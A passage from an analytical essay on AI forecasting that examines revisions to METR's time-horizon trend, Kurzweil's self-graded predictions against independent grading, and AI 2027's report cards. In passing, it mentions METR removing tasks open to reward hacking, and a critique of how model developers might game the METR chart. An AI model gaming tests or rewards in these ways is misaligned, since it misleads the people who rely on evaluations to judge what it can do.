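The new long-run figure in the first row comes from a spliced series. METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it joined their old estimates to the new ones for later models. Because the old and new long-run figures share their earliest points and many of their tasks, their agreement is weak evidence that the trend since 2019 would look the same on the new tasks alone. METR disclosed the splice, marked the three points on its chart and noted that the combined series followed a straight line slightly less closely than the old one.

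For models since 2023, METR described progress as 20% more rapid under the new version. That understates the change. The doubling time is 21% shorter, but the growth rate is its inverse, and 165.3/130.8 is 1.26, so growth is 26% faster. The individual horizons show where the difference came from:

| Model | Horizon, version 1.0 | Horizon, version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
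| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The older models' estimated horizons fell and the newer models' rose, which makes the line between them steeper. In the 640 days between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the horizon grew 16-fold on the old estimates, doubling every 159 days, and 59-fold on the new ones, doubling every 109 days. The models themselves were the same in both measurements, but their estimates changed more than most, so this pair exaggerates the effect.

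The new software explains little of the shift. When METR ran three models on the new tasks in both the old and new software, the results were nearly identical, for example 116 and 119 minutes for o3. METR attributed most of the difference to the tasks and to random variation between runs. It said the trend changed because it had updated the tasks "without having a rigid selection criteria". It considered the new tasks better overall and worth a "slight change in the quantity being estimated".

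That admission makes version 1.1 an open redefinition. METR also corrected the old set by removing or changing tasks with confusing instructions, faulty marking or easy opportunities for reward hacking. The announcement gives only the combined effect of the corrections and the new tasks, so readers can't tell from its figures how much faster growth would look with the corrections alone.

The new doubling time since 2023 is just inside the old estimate's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. As METR acknowledged, that interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Because the old and new task sets overlap heavily, the change is larger than the interval suggests.

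The choice of starting year matters more than the version. Within version 1.1, the doubling time since 2024 is less than half the spliced figure since 2019. The same pattern appeared before METR changed the tasks. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. A citation of METR's doubling time is therefore incomplete unless it gives both the version and the period.

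### A mistake in the fit, and other reasonable fits

The mistaken term that METR removed from its curve fitting in March 2026 was a penalty on steep curves. METR's program scored values of h and β by how well they matched the results, then subtracted an amount that grew with the square of β. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularisation, to avoid extreme estimates. This one made every curve too shallow, and METR had no good reason to favour shallow curves.

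The mistake mattered most for strong models because METR had few tasks long enough to show where those models start to fail. Short tasks therefore largely determine the steepness of the curve, β, and a small error in β produces a large error in the horizon. If a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, its curve falls to 50% at about ten hours when β is 0.6, but at 16 hours when β is 0.5.

METR reported that the penalty in its old method had inflated the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. Removing it therefore makes growth look slightly slower.

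In the note explaining the error, METR also examined choices that were not mistakes. When it replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. That is hard to reconcile with the everyday meaning of "ability", since the altered record had more successes and no new failures. The occasional failures on easy tasks had kept the curve shallow. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

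The note tried about a dozen ways of relating success to task length. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and two for the 80% horizon. The version that best predicted held-out groups of tasks gave every model's curve the same steepness, whereas METR's own method gave each model a separate one.

A few tasks also had a large influence. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the set, changed most models' horizons by no more than 10%, but it lowered Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Four tasks from RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research problems, accounted for almost all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them, and METR thought the high scores were genuine.

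Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR found that 80% of individual attempts were within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four. Tasks that look extremely long are probably shorter than they look, on average, just as the highest scorers on a noisy exam were partly lucky. To measure the effect, METR added more noise to the times, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. With the public tasks also excluded, four ways of fitting the curve gave horizons between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes.

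METR stressed that this extrapolation was very uncertain. Such adjustments mostly affect the newest models, so they can change the growth rate, whereas an error that multiplied every horizon by the same number would not. In the January estimates, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes. Growth from there to 12 hours by February 2026 takes 7.2 doublings, or one about every 88 days. Growth to 5 hours 9 minutes, the lowest of these estimates, takes almost six doublings, or one about every 106 days. Using the lowest estimate instead of 12 hours cuts the latest horizon by more than half but lengthens the doubling time by only a fifth.

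### Above 16 hours

By the spring of 2026 the task set was close to saturation. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a central estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra works at METR and had used the trend in her own forecasts, but she warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. Version 1.1 had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the data barely constrained the far end of Opus 4.6's curve.

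On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. METR's formula gives a horizon even when few tasks are long enough to support one, so METR could have published ever larger numbers. Instead, it set a limit above which forecasters could no longer use the chart to confirm or refute a forecast.

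By August METR also had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It says it lacks the capacity to test every notable model. This affects the frontier rule, because a model that would have set a record doesn't appear on the chart if it isn't tested, and a later model may get credit for the record.

METR published harder tasks on 20 November 2026. The accompanying report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented evidence on public models' ability to do work that could speed up AI research. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

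The new tasks extend the scale by relying less on timed human attempts. Faisal reports that most of their human times are estimates. This is understandable, because paying several professionals to spend weeks on each task would be expensive and slow. But METR's earlier analysis found that estimates were noisier than timed attempts.

The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days that version 1.1 gave for models since 2024. Growth may have slowed, or the new tasks may give a different result for the same models. The 3.6-month figure may also cover a different period, since the press accounts don't state its starting date. Anyone who compares the two figures directly could mistake a change in measurement for a slowdown in AI progress.

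Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) both say the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but its main figure was seven months. This error makes the November result look as if the trend had held almost exactly for 20 months, when growth was almost twice as fast as METR's first headline rate. Later accounts made a similar mistake when they attributed a doubling time of 18 months to Moore's 1965 article.

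METR also added work that a program can't mark. It asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own staff judge the designs. None was good enough for METR to use, although models had improved on these tasks from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" with Claude Opus 5.5. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such work is much harder to study and quantify, and he expects trends in it to remain hard to establish. The 3.6-month rate therefore can't be extended to research judgement.

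### What the minutes mean

In its formula, METR assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models by letting the data determine how difficulty depends on human time. They found that difficulty rose by about the same amount with each doubling, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose.

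Moving from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian compared their two statistical models with a version of METR's method that already predicted better than the official one. Their models were more accurate on all 12 measures when tested on data left out of the fitting. Accuracy improved most for AI models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of the new horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

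If tasks of four and eight minutes are about equally difficult, a slight change in GPT-4's success rate can double or halve its horizon. This may help explain why version 1.1 changed GPT-4's estimate so much. The horizons of both GPT-4 versions were in this range, and they are among the first points in the trend since 2023. The change in doubling time from 165 to 131 days therefore depends partly on horizons whose exact length means little.

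Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each AI model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its minutes are misleading. But Nguyen and Fithian warned that the relationship could become flat or steep again for longer tasks. The November tasks cover that range, and a curve fitted to shorter tasks can't rule out such a change.

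ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which hardly changed the doubling time, also included human attempts that failed. Someone who gives up after three hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than three hours, and including this evidence raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR had left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. METR's own adjustment for noise lowered the horizons, so it isn't clear whether the published ones are too high or too low.

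ErnestScribbler identified one bias that could change the doubling time but couldn't test it without more data from METR. The people who completed the hardest tasks may have been more skilled than those who did the easy ones. If they worked twice as fast as an average professional, that professional would need twice the recorded time for the long tasks, and correcting this would add one doubling to the horizons of the newest models. The horizon would then have doubled 7.5 times instead of 6.5 between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which would shorten the doubling time by about 13%.

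### An S-curve that ran out of room

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (February 2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data supported a levelling-off about as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's estimates for 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. The average squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

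Comparing these errors isn't fair, as the paper acknowledges. The S-curve was fitted to minimise errors in minutes, while METR's trend was fitted to minimise errors in the logarithm of minutes. A ten-minute error is trivial for a three-hour horizon and enormous for a two-minute one, but fitting in minutes counts both equally. The S-curve could therefore do well by closely matching a few recent models, and it also had an extra parameter.

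New models provided a better test. This type of curve reaches half its final height at the inflection point. METR's horizons for the leading models of April and July 2025 were 94 and 109 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes in December 2025, but the lower end of the interval was 110 minutes. Later in February it added Claude Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of that model's interval, about 320 minutes, is well above the ceiling.

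METR's general reason for not using S-curves is that their early part looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for what it gains from training in step-by-step reasoning. They proved that a series of such curves, each starting as the last one slows, can look exponential until the final technology matures. Their fit put the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. On this view, growth continues only if new breakthroughs keep arriving. They presented the model as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. The growth reported in November 2026 does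 not support it, but a slowdown that began in June could take more than five months to become visible.

### Tasks chosen because they can be marked

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the concept of a time horizon soon after METR's chart appeared. He argued that the time people need for a task is a poor guide to whether a machine can do it, so no single task length can mark the limit of what AI can do. METR largely agrees about tasks in general. It expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, and in its own note it calls human time a very imperfect proxy for difficulty.

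For any set of tasks, researchers can measure whether the time humans take predicts an AI model's success. Nguyen and Fithian found that it predicts success well on METR's software tasks as a whole. They also cite two studies in which it did not, METR's study of video understanding and a later study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Marcus's objection therefore applies to a universal time horizon but not to one limited to METR's software tasks.

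Another criticism is that developers train their models for the kind of work METR tests. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that then mattered most, so one or two more successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Most of the 14 involved cybersecurity or machine learning, and OpenAI had openly targeted both. It argued that progress on the chart was unlikely to carry over to other work, though it didn't accuse anyone of training for the chart. Version 1.1 added tasks, but a few can still noticeably affect a model's horizon, as four RE-Bench tasks did for Opus 4.6.

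Companies have now published some evidence on how far METR's results carry over to real work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on work assigned by its own employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate horizons for real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons it extrapolates from METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

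Naam derived those longer horizons, which METR had not measured, from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so an error in the conversion would affect his ratios. The two kinds of work also differ, because METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while employees' requests may be vague or even impossible. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced employee's normal work, and Naam's figures suggest that this warning is very important.

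His claim about growth is the more serious challenge. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels. If every kind of work improved at the same rate, a 33-fold gap would only delay automation by about five doublings. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months is a short period, but if the difference persists, even METR's doubling time won't apply to ordinary work.

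### Which parts of the trend survive

METR's original forecast, with horizons doubling every seven months, was too slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, so the forecast put the frontier at 3.3 hours a year later. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and the lowest adjusted figure was over five. No choice of curve or tasks that METR tried brings the result down to the original forecast. The more general claim, that horizons on well-defined software tasks would keep growing exponentially, held up in every reanalysis.

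The faster rates are new trend claims, so their track records begin when METR published them. In version 1.1, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 5.3 hours. Twelve months later, the horizon would be 37 hours if it doubled every 131 days and 93 hours if it doubled every 89 days. If GPT-6 Astra's working week means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the 131-day rate was much closer. The comparison is rough because it combines results from two sets of tasks. It also dates GPT-6 Astra by METR's report, and using the model's earlier release date would move the result somewhat towards the faster rate.

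Exact horizons are much less reliable than the growth rate, but a forecast based on the rate still has to specify which version of the measurement and which period it uses. A forecast that models will "follow the METR trend" could mean a doubling time of 89 days or 196 days, and after a year the predicted horizons would differ by a factor of almost five.

Readers can work this out because METR published the raw data for both versions, listed the old and new horizons side by side, and gave the doubling time under each. It also keeps a dated log of every model it added and of the March 2026 correction, which made recent models look less impressive. Few other trends in AI are as well documented. The main thing missing from the January revision was a rule for deciding which tasks to include, written before METR saw how models performed on the new ones.

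## Kurzweil's predictions: when the forecaster is also the judge

METR published enough data for outsiders to recalculate its trend, but the futurist Ray Kurzweil's record is harder to check because he made the predictions, decided afterwards what their wording meant, and graded them himself. He gave his 1999 predictions for 2009 a success rate of 86%. When volunteers graded the same predictions, 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true".

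### One curve through five technologies

Most of Kurzweil's predictions rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) states it as the claim that "fundamental measures of information technology follow predictable and exponential trajectories". He argues that progress speeds up because engineers use the latest technology to create the next. Any single technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but as it nears its limits, researchers look harder for a replacement, which starts a new S-curve.

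Kurzweil's best-known chart shows how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money has bought since about 1900. It joins mechanical tabulators, relay machines, valve computers, transistor computers and integrated circuits into one series, with Moore's law as the fifth and latest stretch. Computing power per dollar can be measured for all five technologies, whereas the number of components on a chip applies only to integrated circuits. Forecasters also need this measure to predict how much computing a laboratory will be able to afford in twenty years, and its trend could continue after transistors stop shrinking.

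The single curve also depends on many decisions that readers can't see in it, such as what counts as one calculation on a tabulator, how to price a machine that nobody sold, and which machine represents each year. On a logarithmic axis covering 16 powers of ten, a tenfold error in any of these moves a point by only 6% of the chart's height. Kurzweil calls the growth "perfectly smooth", but the economist William Nordhaus, who compiled his own long series in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), found a major break in the trend around the Second World War.

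Kurzweil answers critics who focus on one technology, as Tuomi did in their 2003 dispute about chips, by saying that the trend continues beyond any particular technology. That makes his claim broader but harder to test. He describes the growth of computing as doubly exponential, so the doubling time itself should keep shrinking. Yet he also cites as support Cooper's law, under which the capacity of a given band of radio spectrum has doubled every 30 months since 1897. That doubling time has not shrunk in a century. If his claim covers both cases, neither a steady rate nor a rising one can count against it.

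The law's scope is flexible too. Some critics asked why razors had gone from one blade to two to four without reaching eight. Kurzweil replied that razors "are not (yet) an information technology". He says medicine has recently become one, and that its progress was linear before. Without an independent test of what an information technology is, anyone can explain a field's failure to grow exponentially by saying it isn't one yet.

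In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) tested Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns by imagining small changes to history. Kurzweil applies the law to biological evolution as well as technology, but a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed life on Earth by millions of years, and a worse Black Death could have held back European industry. They concluded that the general law was "almost certainly in error". They found it much more convincing as a description of recent computing, where growth had continued through several changes of technology.

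Most of the chart shows data that Kurzweil already had when he published the curve. The version in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, had data up to 1998, and by 2010 he had extended it to 2008, so only about ten of its 110 years could test the published curve. The newsletter essay *Halfway to the Singularity* reports a later test. Kurzweil had projected that $1,000 would buy about 10^16 operations per second in 2023, but his own data came out about a hundred times lower. He says that the amount of information technology a dollar buys roughly doubles each year, and at that rate a hundredfold shortfall is a delay of 6.6 years.

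### Two tallies of one book

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* described daily life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to pick out seven when he had made 108, and that 102 of those were correct or "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, published the breakdown in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). In his full report, dated October 2010, Kurzweil counted 147 predictions in the same book.

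| Kurzweil's grade | January 2010 | October 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89 | 115 |
| Essentially correct | 13 | 12 |
| Partially correct | 3 | 17 |
| Wrong, or about ten years off | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 108 | 147 |
| Correct or essentially correct | 94% | 86% |
| Correct | 82% | 78% |

The success rate fell by eight points between the two tallies, although both covered the same book and the same year. The second tally had 26 more correct predictions and 14 more partially correct ones, but one fewer that was essentially correct. Such a percentage depends on how the grader divides the text into separate predictions, and Kurzweil divided it after 2009 was over.

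It is also unclear what date Kurzweil judged his predictions against. He writes that the 115 predictions were entirely correct at the end of 2009, but he often supports them with products from 2010. For example, he had predicted that telephone communication "routinely includes high-resolution moving images". He marked this correct and cited a phone that Apple introduced in June 2010, while acknowledging that most American mobile networks didn't yet offer video calls.

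### What "common" turned out to mean

Kurzweil predicted that "three-dimensional chips are commonly used". In his January reply, he defended this by saying that many if not most semiconductors were now three-dimensional. By October he had narrowed the claim to most chips for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices, but he still graded the prediction "correct". Rennie called three-dimensional chips a niche product and cited a market survey that expected them to reach about 25% of the memory market, and 6% of the rest, by 2015. The two men disagreed about whether "commonly used" meant common in some products or common among all chips.

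Kurzweil predicted that translating telephones, which turn one spoken language into another during a call, would be "commonly used for many language pairs". His main evidence was an iPhone app called Jibbigo, which appeared in October 2009 with Spanish and English and added other languages the next year. He argued that "commonly used" didn't mean ubiquitous, and graded the prediction essentially correct. Elsewhere in the book he had predicted that hearing people would commonly use machines that translate speech. He cited the same app in defense of that prediction and graded it correct.

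Another prediction was that "at least half of all transactions are conducted on-line". Many readers in 1999 probably thought of shopping. Kurzweil marked it correct by citing financial markets, where currency trading alone came to $3.2 trillion a day in 2007 and automated programs split large trades into many small ones. He hadn't specified whether to count transactions by number or by value, or which kinds to include, and he chose the metric after he knew which one would make the prediction correct.

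Kurzweil gave himself passing grades on two predictions even though they missed his own numerical targets. He put the capacity of the human brain at 20 petaflops (20 million billion calculations per second) and predicted that supercomputers would match it by 2009. An IBM machine that fast was due to start work in 2012, and by his own figures it would be nearly eight times as fast as the record holder of late 2010. He graded this prediction essentially correct. He had also predicted that people would harvest idle computers over the internet to create virtual supercomputers "with human brain hardware capacity". The largest such network ran at 3.9 petaflops, less than a fifth of his threshold, but he graded that prediction correct. He added an estimate of 20 to 100 petaflops for Google's servers, but those weren't idle computers belonging to other people.

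Kurzweil didn't use every loophole. He had predicted that a company west of the Mississippi and north of the Mason-Dixon Line, meaning Microsoft, would be worth over a trillion dollars. PetroChina, which is in Beijing and so arguably west of the Mississippi, briefly passed that mark in 2007. He noted this jokingly but marked himself wrong. He also published his reasoning for each grade, so others can dispute them. Rennie nevertheless judged that most of the predictions had so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable".

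### What other graders found

Stuart Armstrong, the lead author of the 2014 paper, was dissatisfied with the ratings he found online, so he graded ten randomly chosen predictions himself. He found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. He then divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who graded them in random order on a five-point scale from true to false and produced 531 assessments. His blog post *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reported the results, along with those of a separate group on Youtopia, a volunteering website. In 2020 he repeated the exercise for the predictions about 2019, with 105 statements and 34 graders.

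| Graders | Year predicted | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia group | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Armstrong told the nine volunteers to count a prediction for 2009 as true if it had come true by 2011. That allowance covers many of the predictions Kurzweil called essentially correct, so a stricter deadline can't explain the gap between 42% and 86%. The volunteers were stricter about meaning. Armstrong asked them to consider whether a prediction would have helped someone planning in 1999, and to give no credit for wording that only looked impressive in retrospect.

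The method has several weaknesses. One volunteer graded all 172 statements, which made up almost a third of the assessments, although averaging by person instead of by assessment changed the results by only about one percentage point. Armstrong and colleagues considered the Youtopia results less rigorous because that exercise was neither blinded nor randomised. Commenters on the 2013 post suggested that some graders may not have known how far technology had advanced by 2009. They also pointed out that the statements weren't independent, since one wrong prediction can make several others wrong.

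Splitting one prediction into several statements can also raise a forecaster's score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would take over the driving on long journeys, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. He counted this as one prediction and marked it wrong. Armstrong's list split it into two statements, and one volunteer reported marking the first false and the second true, which gave the failed forecast half credit for saying that local roads would mostly stay the same.

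None of these scores has a baseline. *Assessing Kurzweil* argues that even 30% is far better than chance, but nobody can say how often a random statement about 2009 would have come true. A fair comparison would need other people's predictions from 1999, equally specific and graded by the same assessors. Armstrong and colleagues called 42% impressive because, in their view, Kurzweil's predictions were often quite specific. They were much more critical of his self-assessment, which they took as a sign that he made poor use of feedback. They recommended paying more attention to his model of exponential growth in computing than to his personal judgement.

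*Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) describes the earlier record as "pretty good for ten-year predictions". The twenty-year predictions did considerably worse, and about half of the 3,078 assessments were "false", the lowest grade. The graders agreed moderately. The average standard deviation was 0.97 on the five-point scale, where 0 would mean that everyone gave the same grade and 2 would mean that half chose "true" and half "false".

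The graders were unanimous on only five statements, which they judged false. All five concerned simulated presence, such as three-dimensional phone calls and convincing artificial touch, so one overoptimistic view of virtual reality probably produced several failures. The best-scoring statement, "The existence of the human underclass continues as an issue", required no insight into technology. Armstrong suspected that most people's predictions in 1999 would have been much worse than Kurzweil's, but he had no comparison group to test this.

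People still repeat Kurzweil's own accuracy figure. The newsletter article *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future* has "86% accuracy" in its full title, though its text explains that he assessed himself.

### Hindsight

A forecaster can grade too generously without intending to deceive. Knowing how events turned out changes people's sense of what they could have expected, an effect called hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Groups told of a different outcome also gave that outcome a higher probability. In another experiment,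 Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but knowing it still affected their answers.

Knowing the outcome can change how a forecaster reads an old prediction. Kurzweil had written that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". After a decade of music players and smartphones, he counted devices carried in pockets as fulfilling the prediction. He defended this by recalling that portable computers in the 1990s were large, heavy and carried under the arm. But Rennie points out that pocket-sized electronic organisers were on sale by the middle of that decade, so Kurzweil's recollection made the technology of the time seem more primitive than it was and his prediction seem bolder.

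Rennie's treatment of a later prediction suggests checking whether a prediction, as interpreted afterward, was already true when it was made. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that "by 2010 computers will disappear" because they would be so small. If this meant only that smartphones and similar devices would take over some of the work of computers, it was already true when he said it, and some of his listeners probably had such devices with them. Read that way, the prediction deserves little credit for still being true in 2010.

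Hindsight can also make graders too harsh, because a correct prediction soon seems obvious. Graders can correct for this by checking what people knew at the time. Admirers often praise Kurzweil for predicting in his 1990 book that people would use networked computers for information and commerce. Rennie found a 1987 *New York Times* article reporting that the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and talk to strangers. This evidence predates the web's success and shows that the idea wasn't new, though it doesn't make the prediction wrong.

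The same bias may affect Armstrong's test of imagined histories. He and his co-authors found it hard to think of a plausible recent past in which computing hadn't grown exponentially, but people who have lived through one outcome usually find the alternatives hard to imagine.

### Almost right, or just early

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what experts say when their forecasts fail. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) draws on about 28,000 forecasts by 284 specialists over some two decades, on questions such as whether the Soviet Communist Party would keep power and whether Canada would break up. For some questions, he also asked the experts beforehand how likely each outcome would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was. Their answers let him calculate how much each expert should change their mind once the outcome was known.

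Experts whose forecasts had failed changed their minds much less than they should have, given their own earlier answers. They were also more likely than successful forecasters to accept arguments that excused a failure. For instance, some who had expected Soviet communism to survive stressed how close the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had come to succeeding. Tetlock listed seven such defences. Five closely resemble arguments in Kurzweil's report, and each of these corresponds to a way of redefining a trend.

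| Tetlock's defence | Parallel in Kurzweil's report | Equivalent change to a trend claim |
|---|---|---|
| Only the timing was off | The 20-petaflop supercomputer, three years late | Extending the period, which lowers the rate |
| It almost happened | Over 100 computers per household, when his figures suggest about 66 | Loosening the tolerance |
| The conditions for the forecast weren't met | Razors are not yet an information technology | Changing which products count |
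| An outside shock intervened | The recession of 2009 was one of the "occasional corrections" he had allowed for | Leaving out the bad years |
| It was the right mistake to make | Critics had expected delays of decades or centuries | Comparing the forecast with a weaker rival instead of the outcome |

The other two defences are that politics is too unpredictable to forecast and that something unlikely happened. Using either to defend a trend would amount to widening its error margin afterwards.

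Tetlock wrote his questions to have clear outcomes, which left his experts little room to argue about the meaning of a word such as "common". Kurzweil could argue about what his words meant, and he did so more than he used any of the defences in the table. In a trend claim, this amounts to changing the metric.

Some of these excuses are sound. A coup can nearly succeed, and a product can be a year late for reasons unrelated to the underlying trend. Tetlock's evidence of bias was that experts used the excuses selectively and seldom admitted that a successful forecast had almost failed. Kurzweil's grades are lopsided in the same way. He graded a prediction that just missed the deadline "essentially correct", but had no grade for one that barely met it. Large-vocabulary dictation software for phones that worked for any speaker became popular in December 2009, weeks before his deadline, and he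 presented it as a sign of how quickly doubters can be proved wrong.

Kurzweil's argument about timing deserves the most attention because it contains some truth. He points out that he made his predictions at ten-year intervals, and critics expected many of them to take decades longer or never happen. He applied the same reasoning in advance to his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, writing that if one passed in 2033 his vision would still be "essentially correct". But Kurzweil also says he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing. By that standard, a forecast that is off by several years does not serve the purpose he wanted it for.

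*Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* mentions a suggestion that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. That could mean they were a fixed ten years late, in which case his predictions for 2019 should come true in 2029, or that progress took twice as long as he expected, in which case they should come true in 2039. Armstrong proposed grading the 2019 predictions again in both years, but noted that many of them would stay true once they came true. Without a deadline, their score is almost bound to rise.

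When an exponential trend runs late, the forecast rate was usually wrong. Suppose a forecaster expects a quantity to double every 12 months, and so to grow about a thousandfold in ten years, but that growth takes 13 years. The quantity actually doubled every 15.6 months. The forecast is too high by a factor of about five after ten years and, if both rates continue, about 25 after twenty. Someone who accepts the first miss as a matter of timing and leaves the rate unchanged will make a much larger error the second time.

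## AI forecasters' report cards in 2026

Kurzweil treated his misses as errors of timing and kept his rates, whereas the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses its misses to revise its rate. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over all coding and then advances to superintelligence within 2027. During 2026 the group graded the scenario twice, on different sets of predictions, and revised its forecasts three times. It explained most of the changes as it made them, so readers can check how much of each result came from new evidence.

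The AI 2027 scenario was faster than the team's median forecasts when it was published. *Introducing AI 2027* explained that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, had already moved his median date for the intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) to 2028. The team kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year and because changing the text would have been annoying. Other members had later medians, and the introduction suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The team therefore expected later grading to show progress somewhat slower than the scenario.

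### Grading by pace

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo scored the scenario with a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means reality kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario predicted a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached that level in October. Growth that took two months in the scenario took about six in reality, a pace of roughly a third.

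The headline figure of about 65% came from averaging within categories such as compute and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These results are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which had grown mostly on schedule. If those seven were exactly on pace, the other eight would have averaged 53%.

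The AI Futures Project said it didn't want compute to dominate the grade because it was less uncertain about how fast compute would grow than about what a given amount of compute could achieve. That is a good reason, and it led to the less flattering number. But the choice shifts the scenario's end date by about a year. The scenario's events span 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 65% of that pace they would take 51 months and end in mid-2029, while at 84% they would take 39 months and end in mid-2028.

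The scenario had AI speeding up AI software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. The grade for this "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, fell because the forecasters had by early 2026 lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, before the scenario began. Relevant evidence included a randomised trial by METR, in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI. The forecasters' new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of that year.

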